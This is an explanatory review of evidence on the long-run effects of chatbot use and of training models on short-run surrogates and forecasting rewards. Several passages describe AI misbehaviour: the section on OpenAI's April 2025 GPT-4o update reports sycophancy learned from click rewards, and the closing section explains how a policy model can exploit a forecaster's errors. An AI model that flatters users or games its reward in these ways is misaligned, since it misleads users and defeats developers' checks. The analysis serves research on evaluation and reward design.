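*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a four-week trial in which OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab asked 981 people to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day. The researchers randomly assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice, and to personal, non-personal or open-ended topics. Questionnaires measured loneliness, time with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and compulsive use.

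On average, participants became very slightly less lonely and spent very slightly less time with other people. The trial had no group without a chatbot, so the season or the holidays might explain both changes. People who used voice were slightly less lonely and less dependent on the chatbot than people who used text for the same time, but heavy use cancelled the advantage. Those who talked to the chatbot longest ended up lonelier and more dependent, but participants chose how long to talk, so loneliness may have caused the heavy use. They averaged only 5.3 minutes a day, which limits what the trial can show about people who talk to chatbots for hours.

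In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025), Kirk, Davidson and colleagues adjusted the internal activations of an open model to produce five versions of a chatbot, from cold and formal to eager for friendship. In the study, 2,028 British adults talked to one version every weekday for four weeks, and another 1,506 had a single conversation. At first, people rated the friendlier versions 11 points more engaging on a 100-point scale, but by the twentieth session the gap was 4 points. The friendlier versions also left people sadder when conversations ended. Four weeks of use produced no discernible benefit to psychological or social health. Kirk and colleagues conclude that short-term ratings, like those developers train on, overestimate how much people will like friendly behaviour in the long term.

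Smaller or more specialised trials give mixed results. *AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026) found that the well-being app Flourish raised resilience and a sense of belonging over six weeks compared with a control group. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) describes a 21-day trial in which 183 people either chatted with an AI companion or played word games. The companion had no overall effect on loneliness, and the word games were more habit-forming.

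Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran the newest trial, reported in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*. They paid 625 American ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either 14 days or one day, and used software to block more than thirty assistants. Most participants used ChatGPT mainly for practical tasks. Loneliness fell by 0.10 standard deviations more in the two-week group, who also met others in person more often. There was no significant effect on mood or broader well-being. Two weeks after the trial ended, the difference in loneliness was 0.16, but only 442 people answered that survey. Some participants said they had asked friends or colleagues for help they would otherwise have sought from AI.

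The table gives the smallest difference each trial could detect with 80% power under the rule of thumb, in standard deviations.

| Trial | People | Length | Comparison | Smallest detectable difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fang and colleagues | 981 | 4 weeks | Two of the three modes, text or voice | 0.22 |
| Kirk and colleagues | 3,534 | 4 weeks | Repeated use and a single conversation | 0.10 |
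| AI companion and word games | 183 | 3 weeks | Companion and word games | 0.42 |
| Zhao and colleagues | 625 | 2 weeks | 14 days and one day without AI | 0.23 |

The rule is too pessimistic for trials that question people several times and adjust for their starting scores. Judging from its p-value, Zhao and colleagues' trial could usually detect a difference of about 0.13. But it would detect a true effect of 0.01 only about 6% of the time, barely more often than it would find an effect when there was none. Estimates that only just pass a test with low power also tend to be too large, so the true effect on loneliness may well be smaller than 0.10. We can learn even less from the finding that the AI companion had no effect, since the trial would probably have missed all but a fairly large one.

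These trials also couldn't reliably detect rare harms. If one user in 10,000 suffered a breakdown in a month, a trial with 981 people would have a 91% chance of seeing no cases, but about 10,000 of 100 million users would be affected. The trials didn't measure what happened to anyone else, such as the friends whom Zhao and colleagues' participants asked for help. Giving up AI for two weeks while everyone else keeps using it is different from living in a society without it.

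Longer studies lose participants. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, a service for talking to invented characters, but only 439 of them (37%) answered a second survey about a year later. Continued companionship with AI predicted lower well-being, but the study did not assign it at random, so unhappy people may have been more likely to keep using it. At the same response rate, a year-long trial would have to recruit about 4,300 people per group to end with 1,600 in each.

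## Short-run measures as substitutes for long-run outcomes

Year-long trials are expensive and lose many of their participants, so researchers often run a short trial and use a short-run measure, called a surrogate, to predict the long-run outcome. Cancer researchers, for example, use tumour size as a surrogate for survival, and a bank could use missed payments in the first six months of a loan as a surrogate for default over three years.

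The hard part of using a short-run measure is estimating the long-run effect from the short-run one. If a bank's payment reminders reduce early missed payments by eight percentage points, the bank still has to work out how many defaults that will prevent.

### The surrogate index

*The Surrogate Index* (Athey, Chetty and colleagues, 2025) uses two datasets to convert short-run measures into estimates of long-run effects. The first consists of old records that contain short-run measures and long-run outcomes, but needn't include who received any treatment. The second comes from a new experiment that records who received the treatment and their short-run measures, but whose long-run outcomes haven't happened yet.

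The researcher first uses the old records to fit a model that predicts the long-run outcome $Y$ from the short-run measures $S$ and background facts $X$, such as income:

$$\mu(s,x) = \mathbb{E}[\,Y \mid S=s,\ X=x,\ \text{old records}\,]$$

This prediction is the surrogate index. The researcher then calculates it for everyone in the new experiment and compares the averages of the two groups. If chance decided who got the treatment, the estimated long-run effect is

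$$\hat\tau = \frac{1}{n_1}\sum_{i\,\in\,\text{treated}} \mu(S_i,X_i) \;-\; \frac{1}{n_0}\sum_{i\,\in\,\text{untreated}} \mu(S_i,X_i)$$

where $n_1$ and $n_0$ are the sizes of the groups.

Suppose that among the bank's finished loans, 95% of borrowers who missed no payment in the first six months went on to repay, compared with 60% of those who missed at least one. In a trial of reminders, 88% of borrowers who get them miss no payment in the first six months, compared with 80% of those who don't. The index predicts that 90.8% of borrowers who get reminders will repay, compared with 88% of those who don't, so the reminders should raise repayment by 2.8 percentage points. The bank has this estimate after six months instead of three years.

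The estimate is right on average if two assumptions hold. Surrogacy, which the statistician Ross Prentice formulated in 1989, requires that the short-run measures capture the treatment's whole effect. Among people with the same $S$ and $X$, knowing who was treated must not help predict $Y$. Reminders would violate this if they also taught borrowers to budget in a way that helped only in the second year. Comparability requires that people with the same $S$ and $X$ have the same distribution of $Y$ in the old records as in the new experiment. It would fail if the old loans ran during a boom and the new ones during a recession.

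Using several short-run measures makes surrogacy more plausible. A school programme might raise later earnings through mathematics, language and social skills, so an index based on mathematics scores alone would miss part of the effect. But the two data sets can't show whether either assumption holds, because no record in them contains both the treatment and the long-run outcome.

### A test on job training

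Athey and colleagues tested the method on an experiment whose long-run results were already known. In the 1980s California ran a programme called GAIN to help welfare recipients find work. In Riverside county, researchers randomly assigned 4,405 people to the programme and 1,040 to a comparison group. Over the next nine years, the programme raised the share of people in work each quarter by an average of 6.4 percentage points.

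Athey and colleagues set aside Riverside's long-run results, fitted the index to data on 13,725 people from three other sites, and checked how many quarters of Riverside data they needed to recover the 6.4 figure. The table compares the index with the simpler method of averaging the effect seen so far.

| Quarters of data | Average effect so far (points) | Surrogate index (points) |
|---|---|---|
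| 1 | 4.9 | 1.1 |
| 3 | 10.4 | 4.2 |
| 6 | 11.7 | 6.1 |
| 12 | 10.8 | 6.5 |
| 24 | 8.5 | 6.4 |

The programme helped people into work quickly, but the advantage faded. Extending the effect from the first 18 months over nine years would have given an estimate nearly double the true figure. The index came close to the true figure because records from the other sites showed how early employment relates to long-run outcomes.

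The test slightly overstates the method's accuracy. The first six quarters make up a sixth of the 36-quarter average, so the index was partly predicting data it already included. Also, we know only in hindsight that six quarters was enough. After two quarters the index gave 3.3 points, about half the true effect, and nobody running a new programme would have known to wait longer.

With the full data, Athey and colleagues could check the assumptions. Once they accounted for six quarters of short-run measures, the programme had almost no further effect on employment, as surrogacy requires. Comparability failed, but only by about one point. When they dropped the surrogacy assumption and kept comparability, the six quarters of data were consistent with any long-run effect from a fall of 18.6 points to a rise of 12.4 points. The precise estimate therefore depends almost entirely on an assumption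 that nobody can check in a new trial. Athey and colleagues propose building a public library of indices that have matched long-run results in earlier experiments, for later researchers to use.

### The surrogate paradox

Sometimes a treatment improves a surrogate that is normally associated with better long-run outcomes, yet makes those outcomes worse. Statisticians call this the surrogate paradox.

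Suppose the bank halves every borrower's payments for the first six months and adds the difference to the later ones. With smaller early payments, 96% of borrowers miss none of them, up from 80%, so the index predicts that repayment will rise from 88% to 93.6%. But the larger later payments push more people into default. Only 85% of borrowers with a clean early record repay, and 50% of the rest, so overall repayment falls to 83.6%.

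Surrogacy fails here because the new schedule affects repayment directly, through the later payments. *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) describes a less obvious failure, which can occur even when the short-run measures carry the whole effect. An unrecorded factor causes it by influencing both the short-run measures and the long-run outcome.

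In lending, savings could play this part. Suppose half of borrowers have savings, and 95% of them repay whether or not they miss an early payment. The other half have none, and 80% of them repay if their early payments are on time but only 40% if not. A new payment app raises on-time payment from 80% to 100% among borrowers with savings, but it confuses some of the others and lowers their on-time payment from 60% to 50%. Overall, on-time payment rises from 70% to 75%, so an index that ignores savings predicts that repayment will rise by 1.5 points. Instead it falls by 2 points, because the app reduces on-time payment among borrowers without savings, the only group whose repayment depends on it. The bank could avoid the mistake by recording savings and including them in $X$, but it would have to know that savings mattered.

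### How often short-run results mislead

Online platforms have the most experience with surrogates, because they run thousands of randomised experiments a year and rarely want to wait for the results. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool*, examined 200 experiments on Netflix's personalisation algorithms, with 1,098 test groups in total. They built an index from the first 14 days of each experiment and compared its results with the average effect over 63 days. The two agreed about 95% of the time on whether there was a significant gain, a significant loss or no significant effect.

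The 95% agreement is less impressive than it sounds, since always predicting "no significant effect" would have matched about 79% of the 63-day results. It is also hard to reconcile with the paper's other numbers. The index found no significant effect in about 86.5% of cases, so it must have disagreed with the 63-day results at least 7.5% of the time.

Of the changes that qualified for launch under the index, 79% showed a significant benefit at 63 days and none turned out significantly harmful. But they included only 65% of all the changes that showed a significant benefit. Zhang and colleagues argue that the time saved justifies the missed launches, because a company could make up for them by running about 53% more experiments, and two-week tests leave room for up to four times as many. This assumes that the gains from separate changes add up.

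The study compares two weeks with nine, a much shorter gap than the one between a loan and its repayment. The 63-day average also includes the first 14 days, so more than a fifth of the days in the "long-term" result were already in the index.

*Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) reports the conclusions of a workshop of 26 specialists from 15 online platforms and four universities. The workshop's standard problem was to use a week of measurements to predict a change's effect on the number of daily users after six months. The participants largely agreed that an effect rarely changes sign between the short and the long run. In 2012, Microsoft researchers reported that they could not find one experiment in which a significant result later became significant in the opposite direction.

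The size of an effect can change over time. A change to badges at Pinterest raised daily use by 7% at first but by only 2.5% later, and the effects of more advertising on the music service Pandora could more than double between two months and a year. Even so, participants found it hard to improve on the simplest surrogate, the early value of the long-run measure itself.

According to the workshop, most cases where short-run and long-run effects have opposite signs fall into three areas. The first is games that press players to spend more, which raises revenue until the players leave. The second is pricing, particularly for bookings, where the best price depends on how far ahead people book. The third is changes to the quality or relevance of what users see, with the best-known examples coming from Facebook and YouTube.

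Facebook randomly chose a group of users and removed some of the quality terms, which pushed down poor content, from the formula that ranked their feeds. Removing the terms against clickbait and "adsfarm" pages had the biggest effect. According to Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues (2024), in *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking*, after one month these users were more active by most measures and saw about 0.4% more items. After two years they were less active than other users. A team that judged the quality terms by the first month would have concluded that the terms reduced activity.

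A short-run drop can also come before a long-run gain. When YouTube lowered the ranking of videos it classed as "trashy" or tabloid-style, watch time had fallen 0.5% after three weeks. After three months it had recovered and was higher than in a control group whose rankings YouTube had not changed.

When Facebook sent people only the notifications most relevant to them, the time they spent on the site fell at first, but after a year it was above the comparison group's. In another experiment, Microsoft deliberately made Bing's search results worse. Users searched more to finish the same task but gradually came back less often. Anyone who used the number of searches as a surrogate for satisfaction would have counted the worse results as an improvement.

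The evidence for the two best-known reversals is second-hand. Cunningham and colleagues take Facebook's one-month figures from an internal document, its two-year result from a journalist's book, and the YouTube result from a remark quoted in another book. They give no size for either of the later effects.

Workshop participants thought that published accounts exaggerate how common reversals are, because a reversal makes a better story. But companies may well miss many reversals. A company usually abandons a change that looks bad after three weeks, so it never learns whether the change would have recovered as YouTube's did. If a change looks good and the company launches it to all users, it has nobody left to compare them with two years later. Sigerson and colleagues acknowledge that systematic public evidence is scarce and that companies choose which experiments to keep running. The workshop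 therefore supports only the claim that reversals are rare among the changes platforms normally test and follow up.

### Learning from past experiments

The workshop preferred surrogates based on past experiments to those based on ordinary records. In ordinary records, people who use a service heavily this week also tend to be using it in six months, partly because they have more free time. Getting someone to use it more this week doesn't give them more free time, so it may not make them more likely to be using it in six months.

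In *Many Hands Make Light Work*, Hartog, Lei and colleagues (2026) developed a method of this kind using 196 experiments from the delivery company DoorDash. It treats each past experiment as one data point and estimates how the effect on day 55 relates to the effects in the first 20 days. For a new experiment, it uses only past experiments whose early effects followed a similar course.

This removes the need for surrogacy at the level of individual users, which matters because many experiments keep treating people after the short-run measurements end. But the method needs many finished long-run experiments, and few companies have them. A bank with three-year loans, for example, might have two or three.

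### When a model is trained on the surrogate

In all these studies, people thought of a change for their own reasons and then used a surrogate to decide whether to keep it. Training a model on the surrogate is different because the training algorithm searches for whatever raises the surrogate most.

Suppose a company tests 200 changes. For 199 of them, the short-run effect lies between −2 and +2 and the long-run effect has the same sign. The last change is manipulative and scores +5 in the short run and −3 in the long run. The short-run effect has the same sign as the long-run effect for 99.5% of the changes, which would be an excellent result in a study like Netflix's. But a procedure that picks the change with the highest short-run score will pick the manipulative one. More short-run data would not help, because the +5 is already an accurate measure of the short-run effect, and the company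 needs to know the long-run effect.

Athey and colleagues give an example from advertising. If past advertisements were informative, people who clicked on them were often interested in the product, so clicks predicted purchases. A clickbait advertisement raises clicks without raising interest in the product, so an index based on clicks would overrate it. Adding time spent on the seller's website to the index would reduce the error, at least until someone designed a page just to keep visitors there. A workshop participant described the same problem with notifications. If past experiments show that use on day 7 predicts use on day 60, a team can raise use on day 7 by sending a notification every seven days, and the old relationship no longer holds.

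Optimising against a surrogate can work when the options are limited. *Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020) reports on a company that used a surrogate index for 18-month revenue to learn which customers to target. It found that policies trained directly on the first one to six months of revenue did no detectably better than the company's existing practice, whereas after the first month the effect estimated from the index was indistinguishable from the realised 18-month effect. According to Sigerson and colleagues, training on the index also gave similar results to training on the true 18-month revenue, although the comparison had too little statistical power to rule out a real difference. The policy could only decide whom to target, so it could not invent a new kind of offer that broke the link between early and later revenue.

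A language model has far more freedom, since it can write anything. For example, OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the GPT-4o update of April 2025 flattered people, reinforced their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged them to act on impulse. OpenAI believes that its training changes, including a new reward based on users' clicks, together weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. It also believes that users' clicks sometimes favour more agreeable replies.

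OpenAI had tested the model before releasing it, and its standard evaluations generally looked good. It also gave the model to a small share of users and tracked their clicks, their choices between pairs of replies and how much they used the product. Those users seemed to like the model. Some expert testers said its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but no evaluation measured sycophancy directly. OpenAI released the update because of the positive signals from users, and later called this the wrong decision.

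The experiment was a weak check because it relied on much the same short-run reactions that had helped train the model. If people reward agreeable replies with a click, a model trained on clicks will do well in a test that counts clicks.

The release began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday OpenAI could see the problem, and that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives before each conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

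Afterwards OpenAI promised to treat behaviour problems, such as deception or an unreliable personality, as reasons to block a release even when experiments on users look good. It said it would add tests for sycophancy, give more weight to experts' impressions, and sometimes let volunteers try a model before release. These changes make people more likely to notice faults that don't show up in the numbers. None of them measures what happens to users over months, although OpenAI had made a promise about long-term satisfaction a few days earlier.

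The flattery was obvious enough for OpenAI to act within four days, so the episode doesn't show how a slow harm would be detected. A model that made people slightly more dependent on it over a year could have passed the same tests and stayed in use.

### What carries over from platforms to training

The platforms' evidence is most useful to a developer choosing between a few finished models. Suppose a company has two versions of a chatbot, neither trained on user retention, and wants to know which will keep more users over six months. The share of users who return in the first few weeks is a reasonable guide, as it has been for most changes to websites. Sigerson and colleagues suggest that chatbots may pose a similar problem, with changes to the model or its system prompt in place of changes to a ranking formula, but they give no results from chatbots.

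There is much less evidence on whether retention, or any other surrogate, is safe to use as a reward. Sigerson and colleagues report that surrogates work well only for experiments of the same type as those that produced them, and a model under training can develop behaviour that no past experiment included. Changing what a chatbot writes also changes the quality of what users see, and content quality is one of the areas where platforms have found reversals. A chatbot that people use every day keeps affecting them after the measurements stop, so surrogacy is unlikely to hold.

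The long-run outcome also has to be the one people care about. Platforms mostly check whether users come back, but a person can come back every day to something they regret, so even a surrogate that predicts retention perfectly would not show whether users benefit. Similarly, a shopper may be satisfied with advice that led to a poor purchase, and a screening programme can detect more breast cancers without preventing later ones.

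Where a company can measure both the surrogate and the true outcome, it can combine them. Chou (2026), in *Blending Proxy Metrics with a North Star*, considers experiments at Netflix in which the true outcome, such as whether subscribers stay, is visible but too noisy to be of much use in a small test. He bases decisions on

$$\hat Z = a\,\hat P + (1-a)\,\hat Y$$

where $\hat P$ is the estimated effect on the surrogate, $\hat Y$ the estimated effect on the true outcome, and $a$ a weight between 0 and 1. The best weight depends on the size of the experiment and on how closely the two effects have moved together in past experiments. With the values Chou uses in his main simulation, his formula gives the surrogate a weight of about 93% when each group has 1,000 people and about 11% when each has 20,000. The weights assume that the new experiment resembles the old ones, so they would be too generous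 to a surrogate that the model had since learned to raise.

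## Training models to predict outcomes

A surrogate index predicts a long-run outcome from a few chosen measurements. A language model can attempt the same prediction from any text, including loan files and recent news. Developers train models to do this on events that have already happened, so they don't have to wait for the outcomes.

### Turning past events into labels

To train a model on outcomes without waiting for them, a developer picks a past date, such as 1 October 2025, and hides everything published after it. The model reads news from before that date and a question that was still open then, such as whether a central bank would cut interest rates by December. It answers with a probability. The developer already knows what happened and can score the answer immediately, and reinforcement learning then makes the reasoning behind better-scoring answers more likely. A bank could do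 the same with finished loans by showing the model only the information available when each application was made.

The score has to be a proper scoring rule, so that honest forecasts do best on average. The Brier score is the usual choice. If $p$ is the forecast probability and $x$ is 1 when the event happens and 0 when it doesn't, the score is $(p-x)^2$. Lower is better, and a forecaster who always answers 50% scores 0.25. A forecaster who believes the event has probability $q$ expects a score of

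$$q(1-p)^2+(1-q)p^2=(p-q)^2+q(1-q)$$

Only the first term depends on the reported forecast, and it is smallest when $p=q$. For a forecaster who believes an event is 70% likely, the table compares expected scores under this rule with those under a rule that penalizes the absolute difference between forecast and result.

| Reported probability | Expected Brier score | Expected plain distance |
|---|---|---|
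| 50% | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 70% | 0.21 | 0.42 |
| 90% | 0.25 | 0.34 |
| 100% | 0.30 | 0.30 |

A model trained to minimize the plain distance between its forecast and the outcome would learn to answer 0% or 100% to every question, because claiming certainty gives the best expected score.

The logarithmic score, $\ln p$ if the event happens and $\ln(1-p)$ if it doesn't, is also proper, and higher is better. The choice between it and the Brier score matters most for rare events. Suppose a disaster happens after one forecaster gave it a 1% chance and another gave it 0.1%. Their Brier scores are 0.980 and 0.998, almost the same, but their log scores are −4.6 and −6.9.

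Honest probabilities score best on average, but luck can favor a worse forecast on a single event. If a die lands on six, a forecaster who gave six a 100% chance scores better than one who correctly gave it one in six. Levy (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting*, tested how much this luck disturbs training. He gave a small model arithmetic problems with answers between 25 and 75, treated each answer as a percentage chance, and used only the result of a coin flip weighted by that chance as the label. In one run the model learned almost as well as it did from the true answers, but in another, with different coin flips, it learned little more than how to format its replies.

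Luck affects a forecaster's score less as the number of questions grows. If the true probability is 50%, it takes about 400 resolved questions to separate a forecaster who says 50% from one who says 60% by two standard errors. In general, it takes about $16\,q(1-q)/\delta^2$ questions, where $q$ is the true probability and $\delta$ is the second forecaster's error.

Levy avoided the randomness of individual results by training on current prices from Polymarket, a site where people bet on events. A model with 1.5 billion parameters trained this way came closer to those prices than the much larger Claude 3.5 Sonnet. This comparison measures only how well a model imitates the market. The method also needs a betting market, and few people bet on questions like what a loan policy will do to a town by 2036.

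### Three experiments from 2026

In *Future-as-Label*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) generated 5,620 yes/no questions from news articles, each about something days to several weeks ahead. A separate language model with access to later news decided what had happened, and the researchers discarded questions it couldn't settle with high confidence. They trained Qwen3-32B, an open model with 32 billion parameters, on 5,120 of the questions, using the log score as its reward. They tested it on the other 500 questions and on 293 that people had written for the forecasting site Metaculus. All the test questions were dated after the training questions.

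On the Metaculus questions, the Brier score improved by 27%, from 0.247 to 0.179. The trained model also beat an untrained model from the same family seven times its size, which scored 0.211. On the generated questions, the improvement was 19%. However, the original model did only about as well as always answering 50%, and Turtel and colleagues don't compare the trained model with human forecasters. They work at Lightning Rod Labs, whose platform generated the data.

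The model in *Future-as-Label* was given its evidence. For *ALPHABET*, Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a model to find its own evidence by searching a news archive restricted to articles available on the forecast date. They had it forecast the same event on several dates, so 1,028 Polymarket events provided 3,965 training tasks. The tests covered events from March to May 2026.

The trained model's Brier score fell from 0.731 to 0.626 on one test and from 0.612 to 0.528 on another. These scores add up the squared errors over every possible answer and can reach 2, so they aren't comparable with those of Turtel and colleagues. Part of the gain came from training on each event at several dates, since a version that saw each event on only one date scored 0.668 on the first test. Using several dates helped most for forecasts made more than 14 days ahead.

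To find out what the model had learned, Ye and colleagues gave several models the articles collected by the trained and untrained models and had them forecast from those articles alone. Using the trained model's articles improved the score by 0.011 to 0.016. Using the trained model as the forecaster improved it by about 0.06, so most of the gain came from turning evidence into better probabilities. The betting crowd still scored much better. By a rough calculation from the log scores, the trained model typically gave the true answer about two-thirds as much probability as the crowd did.

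Afifi, Kiulian and colleagues (2026), in *Do Your Own Research*, also trained a model to search, using 2,113 Polymarket questions with 7 to 90 days left to run. They kept only questions with a market price between 10% and 90%, and hid the price from the model. On 265 later questions, the model scored 0.254 (lower is better), narrowly ahead of Claude Opus 4.5 at 0.256. Afifi and colleagues present this as beating the frontier at about 5% of the cost.

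But 265 questions are far too few to make a gap of 0.002 meaningful, and every model in the comparison would have done better by answering 50% to everything. The crowd scored 0.189, so the questions were at least partly predictable. Training did make the model's probabilities more realistic, cutting the average gap between its stated confidence and how often it was right from 18.5 to 12.8 percentage points. The share of questions it answered also rose from 79% to nearly all.

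### How normalising rewards causes overconfidence

All three experiments trained models with group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). The model answers the same question several times, and the method rewards each answer according to how far it scores above the group's average. The standard version then divides this difference by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, which helps keep the training signal steady but breaks the scoring rule.

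Suppose an event has a true probability of 70%, and the model answers 65% on one attempt and 75% on another. If the event happens, the 75% answer has the better Brier score by 0.06. If it doesn't, the 65% answer is better by 0.14. Weighted by how often each outcome happens, these advantages are equal ($0.7\times0.06 = 0.3\times0.14 = 0.042$), so training leaves the forecast at 70%. Dividing the advantages by the standard deviation of the two scores makes them the same size before weighting. The 75% answer then scores better seven times in ten and worse three times in ten, by the same margin each time, so training pushes the forecast upwards.

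Ye and colleagues derive the general result. With large groups, training on normalised rewards aims at

$$\tilde q(k)\propto\frac{q(k)}{\sigma_k}$$

instead of the true probability $q(k)$ of outcome $k$, where $\sigma_k$ is the standard deviation of the rewards when $k$ happens (a small constant that prevents division by zero is left out here). In the example, the target is about 84%. Once the forecasts reach 84%, the target is higher still.

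They credit Bereket and Leskovec with showing in 2025 that this causes overconfidence on yes/no questions. With more than two possible answers, it can also make forecasts too cautious or shift probability between answers. In their own training runs, normalising made the forecasts too extreme, and both the Brier and log scores got steadily worse. The model's top choice was right about as often as before, so a developer tracking only accuracy would not have noticed that the forecasts were getting worse. Subtracting the average without dividing avoids the problem, and Turtel and colleagues trained their model that way.

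### Information from after the date

A model that has already seen an outcome can appear to forecast it well. Xu, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction*, distinguish feature leakage, in which the material the model reads contains information from after the forecast date, from parametric leakage, in which the model learned the outcome during its original training. Lee, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models*, describe both in studies from around 2024 that claimed near-expert forecasting. Some studies tested models on events that happened before the models' training data ended, and others let search results include documents written after the event.

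To guard against feature leakage, Afifi and colleagues blocked betting sites, removed pages and lines dated after the cutoff, and had another language model check the rest. Filters this strict also remove good evidence. In one recorded run, the model was asked whether Donald Trump would have a diplomatic meeting with Iran by the end of June 2026. The filter rejected the first two pages it tried to open, including a Wikipedia article about his 2018 withdrawal from the nuclear agreement. The model then relied largely on material from the 2024 election campaign, gave a probability of 20%, and earned a good score because no meeting took place.

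Parametric leakage is harder to filter because the later information is in the model's weights. If the bank trains a new language model on its 2022 loans, the model's pretraining data won't show whether a particular borrower repaid, but it will include the steep rise in interest rates that year and the next. The model could give every variable-rate loan a lower score and appear to have predicted the rise, but it would have no such information about future rates when scoring loans granted today.

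The safe remedy is to use only events that happened after the model's training data ended, as all three experiments did. This limits how far ahead developers can train it to forecast. If a model's data ended in July 2025, developers training it in October 2026 can use forecasts of at most 15 months, and a successor with more recent data would have a shorter period to draw on. Training on 25-year forecasts this way would require a model whose data ended in 2001. Lee and colleagues suggest also using older events that a model recalls poorly, but it may still have learned their consequences.

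### From weeks to decades

Since developers can't train models directly on distant outcomes, they would have to hope that skill at forecasting weeks ahead carries over to decades. One way to extend a forecast is to compound it. If an event has probability $f$ each year and the years are independent, the chance that it happens within $T$ years is

$$1-(1-f)^T$$

A 1% annual risk compounds to a 63% risk over a century, but if the true annual risk were 0.5%, the figure would be 39%. A short-run test would be unlikely to distinguish the two annual risks, because by the rule above that takes about 3,200 resolved one-year forecasts. The century figures are also correct only if the annual risk never changes.

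The best direct evidence about long-range forecasting comes from human forecasters. In 1988 and 1997, the psychologist Philip Tetlock asked specialists and other well-informed people for the probability that certain countries would openly become nuclear powers within 5, 10 and 25 years. In 1997 he also asked about changes to national borders. After the 25 years had passed, Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues scored the answers in *Long‐range subjective‐probability forecasts of slow‐motion variables in world politics* (2024).

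Nuclear specialists averaged a Brier score of 0.034 across all periods, compared with 0.057 for non-specialists. Forecasting the base rate for every question would have scored about 0.078. On questions about borders, specialists did no better than non-specialists (0.097 and 0.092). Errors grew with the forecast horizon on both topics, but about two and a half times as fast on borders, where specialist knowledge hadn't helped at short range either. This suggests that short-range skill can carry over to longer horizons when it rests on lasting facts, such as how hard it is to build a nuclear bomb.

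The evidence is thin. Only 13 people took part in 1988 and 34 in 1997, and they spent about a minute on each country. The nuclear results depend on three countries that changed status. Tetlock and colleagues also chose slow-moving subjects to give the forecasters a fair chance, so the results are weak evidence about subjects that change quickly.

Tetlock and colleagues asked forecasters about the chance of nuclear war. Nuclear specialists put it at 5% within ten years, compared with 13% for the others. The specialists scored better because no war happened, but they would have scored worse if one had, so this one outcome is weak evidence of which group forecasts better. For the next hundred years the two groups gave almost the same answer, 40% and 42%, so it made no difference whose record was better. For such risks, Tetlock and colleagues recommend the log score because it penalizes missing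 a catastrophe much more heavily.

Other records are mixed. *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20-30 Year Horizon* (2018) describes a review of forecasts made in 1967 about technology in 2000. About 80% of the forecasts on computers and communication were correct, but fewer than half of those in other fields were. Many old forecasts can't be scored. Open Philanthropy, a charitable funder, found that they were often too vague or nobody had kept the data needed to check them.

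The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports on a 2022 tournament in which 169 experts and superforecasters (people with outstanding records in forecasting contests) made predictions on 172 questions, 38 of which now have known answers. Forecasters' accuracy on those 38 had no significant correlation with their estimates of long-run risks such as human extinction. We therefore can't yet use the tournament's results to decide whose long-run estimates to trust. Short-run skill may still be useful for long-run questions, but nobody yet knows the answers to those. Individual forecasters also failed to beat two simple rules, one predicting no change and one extending the current trend.

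Nobody has scored a language model on a 25-year forecast, because language models haven't existed that long. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) tested models against prediction markets and found that several leading models beat the market when an event was still far off, but the market did better as the event approached. These forecasts reached no further ahead than the life of a betting question. *Can LLM Improve for Expert Forecast Combination* (2025) used a language model to combine economists' forecasts for the euro area. The combined forecast beat a simple average for growth and unemployment one year ahead, but most of the advantage disappeared at two years, apparently because the economists' own forecasts were poor that far ahead.

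A developer could test whether forecasting skill transfers to moderately longer horizons by training a model only on questions that resolve within a month and testing it on questions that take a year. Poor results would be evidence against such transfer, but good results would not show that the skill extends to outcomes decades away.

### Using a forecaster to supervise another model

A good forecaster could supply the missing reward. Suppose a second model, the policy, proposes an action $a$ in situation $x$. The forecaster gives a probability $F(o\mid x,a)$ to each possible result $o$, and the developer decides how much each result is worth, $U(o)$. The policy's reward is

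$$r(x,a)=\sum_o F(o\mid x,a)\,U(o)$$

If the forecaster gives a proposed loan an 85% chance of repayment, and the bank earns 1 on a repaid loan and loses 4 on a default, the reward is the expected profit of 0.25. The reward is available in seconds, while the loan's actual outcome takes three years. Unlike a reward model trained on ratings, the forecaster learned from real results, and the bank can eventually check its predictions against new ones.

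A policy may learn to exploit the forecaster's mistakes. Suppose one loan in 10,000 in the bank's records has no payments due until the end, when the borrower owes everything at once. The forecaster, having seen almost none, gives such loans a 99% chance of repayment when the true chance is 40%. This error adds only about 0.00003 to its average Brier score, too little for a test to pick up. But a policy trained on its forecasts would learn to offer that loan to everybody, because the forecast profit is 0.95 per loan, when the actual result would be an average loss of 2.

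*Methods for Post-training and Elicitation*, part of the UK AI Security Institute's research agenda, describes the same problem in reward models trained on human judgement. The problem may well be worse for written advice, because a policy can choose wording as well as substance. The bank could retrain its forecaster on the new loans, but it would have to wait three years for the results. It could also penalise the policy for proposing loans unlike those in the records, but that would rule out improvements along with mistakes.

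The other danger exists even if every forecast is accurate, because a forecaster learns what usually follows an action, which can differ from what the action causes. In an invented example, a bank has 1,000 borrowers, of whom 200 are in financial difficulty, and it grants payment holidays to 150 of those 200 and to 50 of the other 800. A holiday cuts the default rate from 50% to 40% among borrowers in difficulty and from 5% to 4% among the rest. If the records don't show who was in difficulty, a forecaster can learn only that 31% of borrowers with a holiday defaulted, compared with about 8% of those without. Predicting these rates earns the best Brier score possible from those records, but a policy trained on the predictions would stop granting holidays, although holidays reduce defaults.

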